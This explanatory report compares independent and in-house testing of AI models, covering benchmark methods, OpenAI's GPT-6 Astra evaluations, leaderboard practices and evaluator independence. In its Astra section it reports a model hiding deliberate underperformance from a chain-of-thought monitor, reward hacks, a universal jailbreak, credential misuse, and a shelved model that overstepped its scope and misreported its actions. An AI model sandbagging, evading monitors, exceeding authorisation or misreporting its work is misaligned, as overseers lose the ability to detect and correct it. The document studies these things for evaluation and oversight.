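# Independent evaluation of AI systems compared with in-house testing by companies

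## What testing an AI model involves and who does it

AI evaluation measures what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards hold. The company that builds a model, its developer, usually tests it before release and uses the results to decide whether to release it and with what restrictions. Universities, public research institutes, government bodies, nonprofits and private firms also test models, some at a developer's invitation and some with the same access as any paying customer. Anyone who tests a model, or checks a developer's tests, is an evaluator.

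Most people who rely on an AI test result cannot repeat the test, so they have to judge how far to trust whoever ran it. A hospital buying an AI system faces this problem, as does a legislator deciding whether a model needs restrictions. Some legislatures have begun to address it by law. An Illinois law of July 2026, for example, will require large developers to undergo yearly audits by independent outsiders from 2028 (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*).

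### From a question to a published score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets evaluators compare models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* documents one from start to finish. It comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out work over many steps. The benchmark measures a model's "time horizon", the task length, in hours of skilled human work, beyond which the model is more likely to fail than succeed.

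Testers first choose which risk or ability to examine. That choice limits what a test can show, so even a careful test of hacking ability can't show whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. METR prioritizes risks from models that act with little supervision, so it tests how much technical work a model can finish on its own. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) stresses that much is decided at this planning stage, including which kinds of harm receive attention and how much risk counts as acceptable.

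The tasks METR uses are self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. To find out how long a task takes, METR pays experienced professionals to attempt it under the same instructions as the model and averages the times of those who succeed. Timing people on long tasks is expensive, so METR did it for only 5 of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

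Tasks can also fail to measure the ability they are meant to test. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the largest developers, gives the example in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) of a biological weapons test built from questions about pathogens. A high score might reflect the ability to make a weapon, or only a good knowledge of microbiology.

A model by itself only produces output such as text, so the evaluator connects it to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and feeds the results of each action back to it. The evaluator then uses prompting, tools and effort to bring out the best performance the model is capable of, a process called elicitation. METR does this on a small practice set of tasks, where it picks a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to ability, and keeps a larger set for the real test. The setup affects the score. When METR switched to different testing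 software in January 2026, the estimate for OpenAI's o3 model on the same tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78, and a task-by-task comparison confirmed that o3 had done better with the old software. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, which matters most when the ability being tested is dangerous.

Test results also depend on the exact version of the model. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. After testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the institute tested a newer version with the same name, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

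Models can behave differently from one attempt to the next, so METR runs each task six times, up to a limit on time and on tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes). The resulting 1,000 or so runs could in theory finish in a day, but infrastructure breaks or tasks need repair, and the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. METR spends part of that time looking for reward hacks, which are runs where the model got the points without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. It searches for these with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several human reviewers then decide which runs to score again.

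To turn the runs into one number, METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the human time for a task, t, to the model's chance of success. Such a curve can take this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 80%. Under this formula, it equals h × 4^(−1/β), which is always shorter than h.

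A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not the time the model spends on them, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also doesn't mean the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of similar length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

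METR's estimates have wide margins of error. For Claude Opus 4.5, it reported a time horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. METR (2026) also explained in March that a mistake in the curve-fitting had inflated the results of recent models, and that correcting it lowered them by up to 20%.

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. By May 2026 the strongest models were succeeding at so many of the tasks that METR attached a warning to any measurement above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's next round of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. One open-ended task asked models to design a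 new AI evaluation. METR's staff scored the designs and found none of them useful. No program can check such answers, so the measurement depends partly on the scorers' judgement.

The last step is to report the results. METR publishes a model's horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in its estimate, and it releases its analysis code and data. A developer usually describes its tests and their results in a system card, a document it publishes with the model. System cards often summarise outside tests too, but in varying detail. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that some cards omitted the outside testers' methods and some omitted their names.

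In red-teaming, testers work without fixed tasks and deliberately try to make a model misbehave, for example by rewording a forbidden request until the model complies. The results depend heavily on the testers' skill. A successful attack proves that a fault exists, but a failed one may only mean that the testers did not think of the right approach. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes red-teaming, which stress-tests safeguards, from a method in which specialists use a model on problems from their own field and rate its help. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave biology experts a version trained to answer any request, including harmful ones, and asked them how much it would help a motivated novice.

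### In-house, outside and independent

In-house testing is done by a model's developer, and outside testing is done by anyone else. Independent evaluation is outside testing in which the evaluator chooses its methods, draws its own conclusions and reports them without undue influence from the developer or from those who supply the evaluator's resources. This definition follows *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which adds that an evaluator must be able to repeat its tests and keep working over time.

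Much outside testing is not fully independent of developers. Some of it provides extra labour when a developer's own teams are busy, which the Frontier Model Forum lists among the uses of outside assessors. In other cases the evaluator picks its own methods but does not control publication. OpenAI requires outsiders who test its unreleased models to get its approval before publishing their findings, and says it reviews them for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Kalkar and colleagues argue that because developers hold the models and the data, they largely decide what outsiders assess, who does the assessing, who pays and what the public sees.

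Influence can also come from parties other than the developer. In 2025 Kenya's AI safety institute took part in an international test of AI agents. Its researchers built tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, and the final report lists them as authors. But Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model itself. The Kenyan team made a real contribution but did not control the testing infrastructure it depended on.

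Evaluators and researchers disagree about what makes an evaluator independent. In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, rules out ownership by a developer, other significant business with one, and pay that depends on the findings. Bak-Coleman objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that many of the forum's members share funders and former staff with the industry.

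### Who does the testing

Brundage and colleagues estimated at the start of 2026 that the nonprofits and government institutes specialising in outside testing probably employed only a few hundred people full time. They also found that most evaluators had only black-box access, meaning that they could send a model inputs and read its outputs, as ordinary users can. White-box access, the ability to inspect or modify a model's internal workings, was rare outside the companies that develop the models, except for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

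| Evaluator | Who pays | Usual access | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, on their own models | The developer | Everything, including unreleased versions, internal workings and training records | System cards and research papers, at the developer's discretion |
| Rival developers (OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025) | The company doing the testing | Black-box, with some safeguards relaxed by agreement | Findings on the rival's models; such exchanges are rare |
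| Universities | Research grants, sometimes with free model use from developers | Black-box, as for any user; white-box for open-weight models | Papers and benchmarks, often with code |
| Public research institutes (such as Inria in France) | The state, through research budgets | Mostly the same as universities | Papers, benchmarks and technical reports |
| Government institutes (AISI in the UK, CAISI in the US) | The state | Early access to some unreleased models, by agreement with the developer | Selected findings; AISI shares more than most |
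| Nonprofits (METR, Epoch AI) | Mainly donors | Black-box for most; early versions and internal documents for a few | Scores, methods and reports, sometimes after a developer's review |
| Commercial firms (Apollo Research, Irregular) | Clients, developers among them | Early versions under contract, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Summaries in system cards; fuller reports after a developer's review |

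Organisations can move between these groups. Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deceptive behaviour, worked under a nonprofit sponsor until January 2026, when it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It cited fast-growing market demand for its evaluations and set up a separate team to build monitoring products for AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026).

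OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, and some decline. METR accepts no funding from AI companies but uses large quantities of free tokens from them. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. An evaluator without grants of that size or a public budget has few sources of money other than the companies whose models it tests.

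An evaluator's category does not determine what it may publish. In November 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with far more access than an ordinary user has. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions without restriction, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

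### The argument for trusting outsiders more

The case for giving outside results more weight than a developer's own rests on four premises:

1. Developers gain from favourable results about their own models.
2. That interest can shape the results.
3. Some outside evaluators lack that interest.
4. Those evaluators can see and do enough to find what matters.

If all four hold, the findings of those evaluators deserve more trust than the developer's own findings on the same question.

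Brundage and colleagues argue for the first two premises by describing the position companies are in. A developer competes on speed and market share while also judging whether its own model is too dangerous to sell, and its safety staff may come under pressure to narrow their tests or approve a release early. This pressure can affect the results without anyone lying, because testing involves many defensible choices, including which risk to examine, how long to spend on elicitation, which suspect runs to score again and which figures to publish. The result a developer wants also depends on the test. A developer that wants a high programming score has a reason to keep improving the scaffold, but it has a reason to stop early when checking whether its model could help build a weapon.

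A second argument for outside testing is that close-knit teams tend to suppress doubts and explain away warnings, and a newcomer with different training may notice what they have missed. This would apply even to a company with nothing to gain from a good result. It supports adding outsiders' findings to the developer's, but gives no reason to prefer them where the two conflict.

That preference requires the third and fourth premises to be true of the same evaluator. A university group with no ties to the industry and only black-box access may satisfy the third but not the fourth. A contractor with deep access may satisfy the fourth but fail the third, because its income depends on the developer's next order.

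## How companies test their own models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's in-house testing in enough detail to follow the process from the first warnings to the launch on 3 September 2026.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August, weeks before the launch, OpenAI's own tests could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. The company slowed the release, expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI had also stopped some of Astra's training for two weeks after a security incident involving its models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Before employees could use Astra widely as a coding agent, it had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within the limits that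 its users and developers set.

OpenAI tested several versions of the model. One, called "helpful-only", lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests, so it showed what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. When OpenAI tested the ordinary version with harmful requests, it switched off the public product's outer filters because they could have hidden weaknesses in the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a similar approach for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. Anthropic mostly tests the final versions and chooses for each test between Mythos, which shows the model's underlying abilities, and Fable, which has the safeguards that ordinary users get.

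Under its policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and the use of AI to improve AI. A model can reach a High or Critical level in each area, and a higher level calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI also tested how Astra handled factual questions, users under 18, conversations about self-harm, and malicious instructions hidden in web pages.

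In biology, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI tested this with four sets of laboratory questions and based its thresholds on human experts' scores.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
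| Hands-on knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column counts refusals as correct, because a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer. Astra passed two thresholds without this adjustment and three with it. OpenAI used the more cautious adjusted count and treated Astra as High.

OpenAI ran four other tests for the Critical level, which concerns helping experts create a new threat, and Astra crossed none of the thresholds. Three of the tests were new, and OpenAI said that setting thresholds for them was difficult. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Thresholds like these constrain a developer only if it sets them before seeing the scores.

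Astra did reach Critical in hacking. That level covers a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's security staff had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the staff found that the copy they had given it lacked some of the usual protections. They then had it attack the official version, which it broke into after another 12 hours. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

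OpenAI then wrote an internal report on its safeguards. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based partly on that report, and the company's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

Some of the results counted against a launch. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer, and Astra was much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it wrote there. In one experiment, OpenAI told both models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes and fewer than 11% of Astra's. On launch day, OpenAI published its conclusion that it would probably be unable to catch Astra reliably if the model tried to hide its abilities. It released Astra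 anyway because the model broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in other tests. OpenAI says that, without new ways of showing that a model is aligned, it will not accept a further decline in its ability to monitor models beyond some limit, which it sets itself.

OpenAI ran most of these tests itself. AISI, Apollo Research and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, were among the outside evaluators that tested some of the same areas. Anthropic also ran most of its evaluations itself, and says that outsiders' findings contribute to its risk assessments and launch decisions.

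### The case for in-house testing

Some tests need material that only the developer has. To estimate how often Astra would overstep as a coding assistant, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from records of its own employees' work. It replayed each conversation up to the last step, let Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue from there, and used an automated monitor to grade what they did. The monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra, such as using a secret credential without permission, and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate was about one serious case in 1,600 tasks, so an evaluator with a few hundred tasks would probably have seen none. Finding rare faults takes realistic data and a lot of computing power, and developers have more of both than most outsiders.

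Developers also know what a model saw in training. OpenAI built two of its tests of whether Astra respects restrictions after training had ended, so Astra cannot have trained on them. Outsiders who use a public benchmark often cannot be sure of this. Access to training can also help explain a result. OpenAI could see that Astra's control over its chain of thought grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, which narrows the search for a cause. Anthropic reviewed training data from its model for signs of cheating and lying.

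Timing can also limit outside testing. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. A model can be dangerous while it is still in training or when only employees use it, and the developer's staff may then be the only people able to test it. Outsiders can still make a difference late in the process. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers a later model, which SecureBio received on 26 October, three weeks before its release. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings within four days. It reported that one version, with the outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused them from the start.

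Developers have good reason to keep some findings secret. OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra had broken into because some users might not yet have installed a fix. It also keeps its detailed biological attack scenarios private because they could help an attacker. But it showed those scenarios to selected outsiders, and the security firm Irregular also found severe, previously unknown flaws while testing Astra. The need for secrecy justifies choosing evaluators carefully and binding them to confidentiality much more than it justifies doing without them.

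Developers could give outside evaluators many of the advantages of in-house testing. Some already do this by having outsiders work inside the company as embedded evaluators, with access close to an employee's. These advantages mainly help testers find more, and have little effect on whether a company acts on a bad result or tells the public about it.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has withheld at least one model after in-house safety tests. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor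 on two in-house tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported its own actions. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, attributes this account to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety.

This case shows that in-house tests can stop a release, even of a flagship product a few weeks from launch, which suggests that commercial interest does not always prevail.

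How often this happens is less clear. The public usually learns of a failed in-house test when the company acts on it. If a model narrowly failed and the company released it after a more generous retest, outsiders might never know. OpenAI also set its own standard and was free to choose a lower one. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company credit for the decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for making it. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

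### Choices that can change a result

The choice of scoring rules is one of several that can favour a developer even when everything it reports is true. HealthBench tests how well models answer health questions, and on its unadjusted scores GPT-6 Astra, with 56.9, is behind the older GPT-5.5, with 58.4. OpenAI prefers to adjust for length because longer answers have more chances to earn points. After the adjustment, Astra leads by 58.3 to 56.5. The argument for adjusting is sound, and OpenAI published both sets of figures, but a company could publish only the more flattering set.

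The developer also decides what a score means. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have interpreted high scores on tests that may have been "saturated", or too easy to distinguish between strong models. Two of the biology tests that put Astra over the High threshold may have been saturated, but OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution. Anthropic tested whether a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could run campaigns to manipulate people, and the score fell within the range that its policy associates with a higher level of risk. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. Both companies explained their reasoning, and both interpretations are defensible, but they handled possible saturation in opposite ways, and each was judging a model it wanted to sell.

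Developers also choose which tests to keep. For Astra, OpenAI retired several hacking tests that had become too easy and two faulty biology tests. In one biology test, the name of a setting revealed the number of correct answers, and some earlier versions of the model had detected this. Dropping a test like that is good practice, and OpenAI ran both biology tests once more so that readers could see the scores. Without such a final run, outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company dropped a test because it was faulty or because the results were inconvenient. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that inform a risk level from "additional informational assessments". This makes it clearer which results count towards the risk level, provided the company sorts the tests before running them.

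The number of attempts can matter more than any of this. If a model solves a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds half the time on every task would score 50% with one attempt per task and about 94% if it had four attempts and only one needed to succeed. The single-attempt score is closer to what a customer making one request will experience, and the four-attempt score is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying. OpenAI reports both kinds of score for a test of reverse engineering, in which Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts. Comparing one company's single-attempt score with another's best of several is misleading.

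### Moving set-ups on SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can write code that fixes 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI published this version of SWE-bench in August 2024, and AI developers soon used it to advertise their models.

In *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025), Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 62.3% of the 500 tasks. Eleven tasks did not work on Anthropic's computers, and the score on the other 489 was 63.7%. A more elaborate set-up raised the score on those 489 tasks to 70.3% without any change to the model. In that set-up, the model wrote several solutions to each problem, those that broke existing tests were discarded, and a second model picked the best of the rest. Three months later, in *Introducing Claude 4* (2025), Anthropic dropped a planning tool that it had given the earlier model and scored all 500 tasks.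 The difference between the two generations' scores therefore reflects changes to the test as well as to the models.

Leaving out tasks can make companies' scores hard to compare. In August 2025 OpenAI reported a score of 74.9% for GPT-5 on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, two days after Anthropic reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI had scored 477 tasks and Anthropic all 500. GPT-5 would have scored about 71.5% if it had failed all 23 missing tasks, and about 76.1% if it had solved them all. Opus 4.1's score falls inside that range, so it is unclear from the published scores which model was ahead. Both companies disclosed the number of tasks, but people who quote a score rarely mention it.

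Outside testers change their set-ups too, so outside testing doesn't remove the problem. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks in *SWE-bench Verified*, the ones it has validated on its own infrastructure, and reports that it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. SWE-bench's maintainers run every model with the same minimal software, but warn that results from versions 1 and 2 are not necessarily comparable. Still, each of these outsiders uses one set-up for all the models it tests at a given time, whereas Anthropic generally takes its figures for rival models from the rivals' own publications or from public leaderboards.

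In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI called the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the tasks or their solutions in training. The company recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI later wrote that flawed evaluations can also misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe enough to use. A model that has memorised solutions looks more capable than it is, so a risk estimate based on its score is also wrong.

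### Private attempts on a public leaderboard

A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) investigates this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes produce a public ranking. The study covers about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers, between January 2024 and April 2025.

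"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper about the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, found that a few large companies could test unreleased versions of their models privately and withhold the scores. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even when all the versions are equally good, because each score includes some luck. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best of 27 equal versions will on average score about two standard deviations above its true level. To check how much luck affected the scores, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which received 1,069 and 1,052 points.

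Companies also gain data from taking part, since they can see what users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models had received 29.7% between them. They also trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data. Its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix.

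LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. It said that any developer could submit versions for private testing and that its policy had been public for a year. It objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so it can't show what would happen with human voters. It also argued that the benefit of picking the best score is small and fades as new votes come in after release. New votes will correct a score that was high by luck, but if one of 27 versions is actually better at pleasing Arena voters, it will keep its lead, though it may be no better at anything else.

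The study has a conflict of interest, as several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller developer whose models compete on the same leaderboard. But an earlier case raised the study's central concern independently of them. Earlier in April 2025, Meta had advertised that an "experimental" Llama 4 model tuned for conversation ranked second on the leaderboard. The version the public could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it updated its own policies. After the study appeared, LMArena agreed to revise how it selects models for contests but declined to publish scores for versions that developers never release.

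## What makes an evaluator independent

Outside testing can correct for a developer's choices about set-ups, scoring and publication only if the evaluator is free to choose differently. That freedom depends partly on who supplies the models, computers and money, which Adan and colleagues study. Their definition of independence has three conditions: freedom to choose methods and report findings without undue influence, the ability to run and repeat tests, and continuity over time.

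An evaluator can meet one condition for independence and fail another. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, AISI could not properly test the final configuration. AISI had reached its own conclusion about the safeguards but could not check whether it still held. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or its surrounding software can make an audit's findings misleading within days or weeks, so a single test soon loses value, even if the evaluator was free to reach its own conclusions.

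Deciding which influence is "undue" takes judgement. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors in an audit, which is a form of influence, but they don't want companies to sway its conclusions.

An earlier standard, AEF-1, covers some of the same ground. Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues wrote it for the AI Evaluator Forum in 2025, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists METR's staff among the contributors. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, an evaluator needs:

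- freedom to send the model any queries it likes, and ideally white-box access
- enough computing power to explore and to refine its tests
- enough time for a thorough assessment
- control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results
- openness about its methods.

The AEF-1 standard applies to one evaluation at a time. An evaluator could meet it for one evaluation and lose access before the next, so Adan and colleagues add continuity as a condition. Their own three conditions leave out openness about methods. They also object that most of the organisations behind standards such as AEF-1 already have the resources to meet those standards.

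### Designing a test and controlling its resources

Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of authority. Design authority is the power to decide what a test measures, which tasks it contains and how to score them. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs. A team has infrastructure authority if no provider can withdraw these resources at its own discretion during the funded period. A foundation's grant therefore counts as the team's own resource, while free credits from a technology company count as only partly under the team's control.

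Teams can also help design an evaluation without controlling it. An institute that writes tasks in its own language decides some of the content, but another institute may still decide what counts as harm and how to score the answers.

The two kinds of authority combine into four configurations:

| | Others control the resources | The evaluator controls the resources, at least partly |
|---|---|---|
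| Others design the test | Extractive collaboration | Execution without design |
| The evaluator designs the test | Dependent innovation | Constrained independence |

Even the most favourable arrangement, in which a team controls both the design and the resources of an evaluation, is "constrained", because the team may still lack the money or staff to expand or continue its work.

### Twelve projects in Africa

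The researchers looked for African AI evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They began with more than 200 candidate sources, assessed 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Three of the researchers each coded every project using public documents, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Project | What it examined | Who designed it | Who controlled the resources | Independence of African participants |
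|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint test in ten languages | Harmful answers from two open-weight models | Others | Others | None |
| Joint test of AI agents | Data leaks, fraud and hacking | Partly African | Others | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech and Google Research | Language models' knowledge of herbal remedies | Others | Others | Not assessed |
| University of Barcelona | A model that reads fetal ultrasound scans | Others | Others | Not assessed |
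| Uhura | Science questions and truthfulness in six languages | African team | Others | Partial |
| AfroBench | 15 kinds of task in 64 languages | African team | Others | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Three kinds of task in 17 languages | African team | Others | Partial |
| Qhala | Flaws in the health benchmark HealthBench | African team | None used | Of the critique only |
| Rwandan-led review | Published studies of AI in universities | African team | None used | Of the analysis only |
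| Lelapa AI | Its own small language model | African team | Partly African | Partial |
| Sunbird AI | Its own speech recognition models | African team | African team | High |
| SAfriSenti | Sentiment in tweets in five languages | African team | African team | High |

Lelapa AI relied on credits from Microsoft, but its venture funding gave it some protection if Microsoft withdrew them. This may be why the researchers rated its control of resources above that of the benchmark teams, which also used credits.

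In this sample, design authority alone never raised a team's independence above "partial". Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions partly build in this result. The finding does little to test those definitions, because their scale makes it almost automatic. A team that controls design and publication still scores "partial" if it depends on infrastructure that others can withdraw.

The three teams in the most favourable configuration were largely free of pressure from suppliers, but they worked on models they had built or adapted themselves, so there was no outside developer to put pressure on them. Their cases therefore provide little evidence about whether an evaluator with its own computers can resist pressure from a company whose product it criticises.

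The details of the projects are more informative than the ratings. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for the Barcelona study, which ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, so the cost of hardware can't have kept those hospitals out of the design and analysis. Sunbird's study needed only about 20 hours on high-end processors, and SAfriSenti relied on university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. A team can therefore control its own resources for modest tests at low cost.

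Continuity was much harder to achieve. All twelve projects ran on temporary resources, and IrokoBench combined five sources of support. None of the credit and grant programmes the teams used offers long-term access that renews automatically. The companies among the providers don't disclose their rules on what researchers may publish. None of the eight evaluations with an African evaluator documents all of AEF-1's minimum conditions, though Adan and colleagues add that few academic evaluations anywhere would.

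### Three international tests

Poverty could explain much of this, so the researchers also examined joint tests by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a mostly wealthy group of governments formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

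The institutes held joint tests in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Adan and colleagues used the published reports to code 29 records, each describing one institute's part in one test. Singapore and the United Kingdom led and ran models in all three tests. Japan and the United States each led one test and ran models in it. Australia ran models in two tests without leading either, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office each ran models in one. Adan and colleagues use the AI Office as their example of running tests without designing them, because it ran hacking tests in July but has no recorded part in their design. Canada and Kenya have no recorded model runs in any of the three tests.

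Kenya's part in the design grew between the two later tests. In February its institute labelled answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In July it contributed ten fraud and impersonation tasks, and France was the only other institute to write new tasks without leading. Singapore then ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and supplied the instructions for judging the answers. Three other institutes contributed substantially to the July design without leading, and all three ran models themselves. The Kenyan institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no dedicated computing power on the public record. The documents also do not give it a right to rerun the tests or reuse the tools it helped build.

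Canada is a rich country and had a similar role, so national income can't fully explain who ran the models. The documents do not show whether either institute wanted a larger role. They may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

Adan and colleagues suggest that the division of labour may have hidden errors. In July, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model, and disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part, and Kenya did not control the scoring, so the people best placed to notice mistakes had little power to correct them. In the February test, however, disagreement was highest for Japanese, at 18.9%, even though Japan had co-led that test. Some of the errors probably occurred because particular languages are hard to score automatically, whoever is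 in charge.

### Applying the definition to hard cases

METR takes no money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does use the companies' free credits. It chooses its own methods, and its donors pay its staff, which gives it some continuity. Its ability to repeat tests is less secure. If a company stopped providing credits, METR could use its donors' money to buy access to the company's public models, but it could not buy access to unreleased ones.

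This dependence also affects what METR reports. METR explains in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good working relationships with companies influenced the process. It let companies withdraw silently, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Most editors would cut such claims anyway, but METR also had its relationships with the companies to protect.

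A university group funded by a developer is in a weaker position. The closest example in Adan and colleagues' study is Uhura, although Masakhane, a research community rather than a university, designed it. The team tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic with free credits from OpenAI. It published its results, so it had some freedom of method and publication, but several of its authors worked for OpenAI, one of the companies being tested. The team could repeat its tests only while it had access, and it had no documented right to renew its credits.

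A cash grant from the developer would look better under the study's coding rule, provided the company could not take the money back during the grant period. The group would still have a reason to please the company before asking for another grant. Apollo Research avoids this problem. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it accepts only payment under contract from organisations it evaluates, not miscellaneous grants.

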